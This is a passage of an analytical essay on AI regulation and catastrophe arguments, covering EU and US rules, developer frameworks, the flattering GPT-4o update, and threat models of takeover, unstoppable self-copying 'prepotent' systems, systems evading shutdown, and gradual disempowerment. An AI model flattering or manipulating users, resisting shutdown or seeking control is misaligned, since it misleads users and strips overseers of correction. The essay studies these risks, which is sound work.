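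The DSA is the most useful of these rules because its risk assessment doesn't depend on intent. OpenAI will have to consider effects on users' mental well-being, whether or not anyone intended them. Services must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. That requirement might not have stopped the April update, which OpenAI expected to be subtle.

The other rules fit less well. Flattery that a model learns from user ratings is hard to describe as "strategic distortion", and an ordinary factual mistake is not manipulation. An incident report would be due only after serious harm, and someone would have to connect that harm to the model.

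#### Many small firms with the same supplier

Suppose 300 companies each run an advice app with 300,000 EU users, and all of the apps use one supplier's model. A mistake in the model could reach 90 million users, but no single app comes near the DSA's threshold of 45 million, and the DSA does not add the apps' users together.

The AI Act works better in this case because its duties follow the model. A supplier whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train has to assess the risks of the model's use across all the apps. The Commission could extend these duties to a smaller model by designating it, but 300 companies are far fewer than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. The number of registered users is also a poor measure of reach for models that anyone can download without an account. Even where the duties apply, they don't limit how many companies depend on one model, so they reduce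 the chance of a correlated error more than its possible size.

### The case for numerical thresholds

Thresholds are easy to apply. A company can count its users or estimate in advance how many computing operations training will take. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a system has changed anyone's mind, which has required experiments with tens of thousands of people. Small companies also avoid legal uncertainty when the threshold is a clear number.

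The European Commission can revise the computing threshold, or add others, without a new law. It says it may do this so that the rules continue to single out the most advanced models. It can also designate individual models, which helps correct for a threshold that misses something important.

These are good reasons to use thresholds to decide who must carry out an assessment, but weaker reasons to treat everything below a threshold as safe. Lowering the 10²⁵ figure wouldn't solve the problem of small persuasive models, because a figure low enough to include the small Llama would also include many models that nobody uses for persuasion.

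The thresholds are also only as reliable as the numbers companies supply. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

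### Persuasion in developers' own frameworks

AI companies also publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Persuasion was one of four categories tracked in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because of its persuasion score.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories. It limited the list to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that were plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

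Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It was concerned that people could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it.

The experiments give some support to OpenAI's reasoning. The effect of a persuasive conversation mostly faded within months, and corrections worked well when people received them. But a change that fades after an election can still affect who governs for years, and a person can't always undo a decision made on bad advice.

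OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update nine days after dropping persuasion from its tracked categories. Keeping the category would probably not have prevented the release, because tests of how well a model argues for a political position don't measure how readily it agrees with its user. OpenAI still has to assess its systemic-risk models for harmful manipulation because it has signed the EU's code.

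### Reports of serious incidents

The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so no deadline applies while an error goes unnoticed.

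Two American states have similar laws for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

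The state laws mainly concern catastrophic risks. California's definition of such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave a million voters the wrong registration deadline would probably not trigger a report in either state. In the EU, it would trigger one only if the error counted as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

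## Whether fallible AI could cause a catastrophe

In debates about the future of AI, "catastrophe" usually means something far worse than it does in California's reporting law. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives as examples human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

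No AI failure so far has come close to causing a catastrophe. The best-known scenarios involve a future superintelligence that outwits everyone, but others require only systems that are capable, widely used and sometimes wrong.

### The incompetence gap

A more capable system may make more dangerous mistakes, because people give it harder things to do. Some writers on AI risk use the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what a system will attempt and what it can do reliably. The argument that this gap is dangerous has five steps:

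1. People and machines become reliable at a task largely by failing at it and correcting their mistakes.
2. Failure costs almost nothing in a game of chess but a great deal in a hospital or a war, so practice is scarce where mistakes matter most.
3. On tasks with little practice, a system has to generalise from what it learned elsewhere, and it does so imperfectly.
4. As systems improve, people trust them with more tasks of this kind.
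5. Some of their mistakes will therefore occur where a mistake does enormous harm.

Even a superintelligence would face this problem on a task that nobody had ever tried.

Some of the best evidence for the early steps comes from sceptics of AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through repeated rounds of testing and data collection, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

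One example of imperfect generalisation is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

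An AI system can become more reliable at each step and still fail more often, if people give it longer tasks. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and people give it tasks of 10 steps. It completes about 90% of them without a mistake (0.99¹⁰). Its successor gets 99.9% of steps right, so people give it tasks of 1,000 steps, and it completes only about 37% without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches them, so a model that checks its own work would do better.

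People might use such systems anyway for several reasons. A system may be cheap enough to be worth using even if it makes more mistakes than a person, as Bales points out. Another system may make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents, because many connected services depend on it. A company that waits for proof of safety can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. After a system has done well on ordinary tasks for a long time, people are also less inclined to check its work.

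The argument makes serious accidents plausible. Its weakest step is the last one, from accidents to existential catastrophe, which would require a mistake that spreads faster than people can correct it or that nobody can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to perform well on small tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before it ran a factory. This filter works for faults that appear in everyday use, but less well for faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as the queue for remote help that stranded Waymo's cars during a power cut.

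Evidence that more capable systems have fewer serious failures in their first months on a new kind of task would count strongly against the incompetence gap. So would evidence that they reliably turn down work they can't do well.

### The effect of errors on takeovers and accidents

Mistakes make a deliberate takeover by AI harder, because a takeover needs many things to go right. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

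Correlated errors can make accidents rarer but much more severe, which matters more for the risk of a catastrophe than the average number of accidents does. Suppose 1,000 critical facilities each use different AI software, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous failure in any year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is almost 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If all the facilities use the same software and fail together, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but a disaster would affect all 1,000 at once.

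Unreliability also gives only limited protection against takeover. If nobody stops the system after a failed attempt, it can try again, and it would have a 73% chance of completing the 20-step plan at least once in ten attempts. Unreliability therefore helps mainly when people notice the failures and respond to them. A failed attempt could also do great damage. For example, an AI agent might disable a power grid's safety systems and then lose control of the grid, which could leave millions of people without electricity.

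### Systems that nobody can stop

An AI system could be impossible to stop even if it isn't all-powerful. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if using it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions. The change must be at least as great as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It must also be one that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed that they should. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it.

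Neither condition requires the system to be right about most things. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a virus that kills a large animal by using the animal's cells to make copies of itself. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, and only has to solve the specific problem of getting past the immune system. An AI system that copied itself and used up resources faster than people could react might be prepotent in the same way.

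They also suggest that it could be enough for a system to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, or to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. A system with just one of these abilities could be dangerous without being a superintelligence.

A prepotent system would not necessarily kill everyone, so Critch and Krueger add the "human fragility argument". People can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need oxygen, clean water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it unlivable for people, and an unstoppable system that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably cause one of those changes.

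That conclusion treats the system almost as if someone had picked it at random from all possible systems. Developers train AI on human writing and sell it to human customers, which rules out many of the lethal systems, though perhaps not enough. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, but they don't estimate it.

The virus comparison also has limits. Viruses evolve through vast numbers of failed variants, and many infections do little harm. Engineers can change their defences faster than animals can evolve new immune systems. Copies of an AI system need chips, electricity and repairs, most of which depend on human work.

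The hardest condition to meet is that people couldn't stop the system even if they all agreed to. If everyone alive today wanted to shut down the world's data centres, they could. Critch and Krueger note that some technology is already difficult to switch off by legitimate means. The internet, for example, has no owner. They also describe how AI could lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. This seems the more realistic danger, because people rarely all agree on anything.

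A prepotent system might also arise without anyone recognising it. In one hypothetical example, a group runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds and uses the algorithm. Neither group built a prepotent system by itself or was responsible for checking the combination.

Shutdown drills could test part of this argument. If operators could repeatedly find and switch off every copy of a capable system, including copies on other people's computers, prepotence would look much less likely. The drills would have to include systems that try to avoid being switched off.

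### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. All three also need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people completely. If AI does most of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

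About 60% of US income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the country's output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If companies use AI instead of workers, more of the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses have less reason to make things for everyone else.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a state funded by oil revenue, which can often ignore its citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd, which automated forces might not do. Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. This limit weakens if AI systems can spread ideas among themselves.

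A solution in one area can create a problem in another. If the government pays an income to everyone who has lost their job to AI, they can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow it down. A country that slows AI down may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the worst case, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The early stages could look like success, with fast economic growth and efficient public services.

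None of this requires an AI system to want power, or even to make mistakes. But an AI system that is worse than people can also replace them if it is cheap, although people usually assume it would have to be better. In one piece of online fiction, a company replaces architects with a chatbot. A developer uses it to design a block of flats and loves the result. The building turns out to have no boiler room, no wheelchair access and a permanent mould problem, but the design was so cheap that the developer still makes a bigger profit than usual. The tenants have to live with the defects because they have few other places to go.

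A developer can gain from using flawed design software if its tenants pay for most of the defects. Suppose an architect charges $100,000 and the software costs $10,000, but the software's design adds $200,000 in heating and repair bills. If the developer pays a quarter of those bills and the tenants pay the rest, the developer saves $90,000 on the design and loses $50,000 on the defects, so it gains $40,000 while the tenants lose $150,000.

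In the story, the same thing happens to other professions, and the few remaining experts can't keep up with the errors. The story ends when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The author considers these events very unlikely, partly because the public would demand regulation long before then. The story is useful mainly because it shows that the danger depends on more than the quality of the technology. Mediocre AI can spread if the people who choose it don't suffer from its mistakes, and even a well-meaning system can do harm if people trust it too much.

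The most doubtful premise in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people who are no longer needed for work will lose their political power. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy with a large oil income, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries even though they do little paid work, but the state still depends on other people's work. No society has yet tested what happens when the state doesn't need its people to work.

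Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could support or undermine their argument. These include labour's share of income, the share of large business decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic processes still influence what governments do. Economic growth alone would be poor evidence either way. Their argument would be weaker if AI took over much of the work in some country while ordinary people kept their share of income and could still vote out a government and change its policies.

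### Accumulated damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into important networks, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust any source of information enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

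Bales similarly argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that the combined result will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. The argument therefore doesn't involve a takeover by a superintelligence. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and claims only that a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, so the paper is little help in estimating how likely one is.

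There is already good evidence that AI will cause several kinds of harm. There is also some support for the claim that these harms interact. For example, false information is more dangerous during a blackout because people can't easily check it. The support for the step from there to a permanent collapse is much weaker. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery, since it spread around the world and killed millions of people without causing civilisation to collapse.

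Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose AI failures do 5 units of damage every year, and society repairs half of the damage left over from earlier years. The total levels off at 10 units (5 ÷ 0.5). If society repairs only a tenth each year, the total rises towards 50 (5 ÷ 0.1). A society that would collapse at 30 units would survive at the higher repair rate but not at the lower one. A long list of AI harms therefore does not show that AI could cause a catastrophe unless the harms also increase over time or weaken the institutions that repair them.

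Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas history is full of conflict over new technology. The criticism is strong but slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people who noticed the problem might still fail to stop it. But neither paper explains in much detail how resistance would work or when it would succeed.

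Today's AI systems have met plenty of resistance. Renters sued over pricing software, two states restricted it, and California banned Waymo from its freeways. People have also resisted losing AI systems, as when ChatGPT users protested against the removal of the flattering GPT-4o. Jedlička expects both attachment and hostility to AI to shape what happens.

Resistance doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations about advanced AI, perhaps before the AI exists. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might attack first, even if the AI couldn't provide one.

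The accumulative argument would be stronger if societies took longer to recover from each AI-related attack, outage or market fall as the use of AI increased, and weaker if they recovered faster.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its environment. A system can become extremely capable without gaining much power if people don't give it access to money, equipment or important decisions. Many safety researchers assume that capable systems will become powerful and try to give them safe goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent them from becoming powerful.

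They think this can work without a person approving every action, and that people would often give such approval without checking properly. Engineers already have other methods, such as audits, automatic shutdown when a measurement passes a safe limit, and giving each program access only to what it needs. These methods protect against both ordinary faults and bad intentions.

Their second claim is that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only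 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Markets and regulators can also punish unsafe companies. Uber was lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving business, while the more careful Waymo became the industry leader. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this works less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Chatbots and search summaries seem closer to social media than to cars in this respect.

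Their third claim is that society can become more resilient (better able to absorb a shock and keep working). They recommend protecting the free press, reporting AI failures, setting up early warning systems and helping defenders use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everything built on it. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, which also suggests that adding suppliers would help less than it seems.

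Some of this advice conflicts with the advice that follows from prepotence. Publishing powerful models for anyone to download increases competition and helps defenders, but nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that publishing models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they favour cautious openness for now and say policymakers should be ready to change course.

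They also regard Kasirzadeh's distinction as close to their own view, since they worry more about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of trust than about a sudden takeover. They doubt that these harms would be existential. They explicitly exclude military AI, which is a large gap in an argument about catastrophe because armed forces keep their systems secret, face strong pressure to match their enemies, and control the weapons that could do the most damage in the shortest time.

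### Evidence on speed and persuasion from 2026

Evidence from 2026 supports part of the argument that AI adoption will be slow. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of financial firms gave AI agents broad autonomy. Waymo's fleet almost quadrupled between May 2025 and November 2026, but only after many years of testing, and regulators could still restrict it.

The claim fits consumer chatbots much less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but OpenAI's estimates suggest that many people with suicidal thoughts already talk to ChatGPT. People already had the chatbot for recipes and emails, and some began to use it in a crisis, without any hospital first testing it for this purpose and deciding to adopt it. An organisation's careful adoption process offers little protection when individuals can move from trivial uses to serious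 ones on their own.

The essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. This doesn't refute the prediction, because donating part of a £1 bonus to charity, as participants were asked to do, is barely against anyone's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 because people often donate willingly.

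It does weaken their reasons for the prediction. They argued that people are already nearly as persuasive as anyone can be, and that speed matters in few real-world tasks. But the AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, so speed may matter a lot in persuasion.

*ai is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the essay, also disputes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change by 2035, but argues that AI could still transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

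In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that many people had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They argued that one product release is weak evidence of AI's long-term direction. This applies equally to an impressive release. In the original essay, they proposed a better test, which is to track how fast people and organisations adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences. Their view would be hard to defend if hospitals, armies or power companies handed critical decisions to a new AI system within a few years of its arrival and couldn't take them back when it failed.
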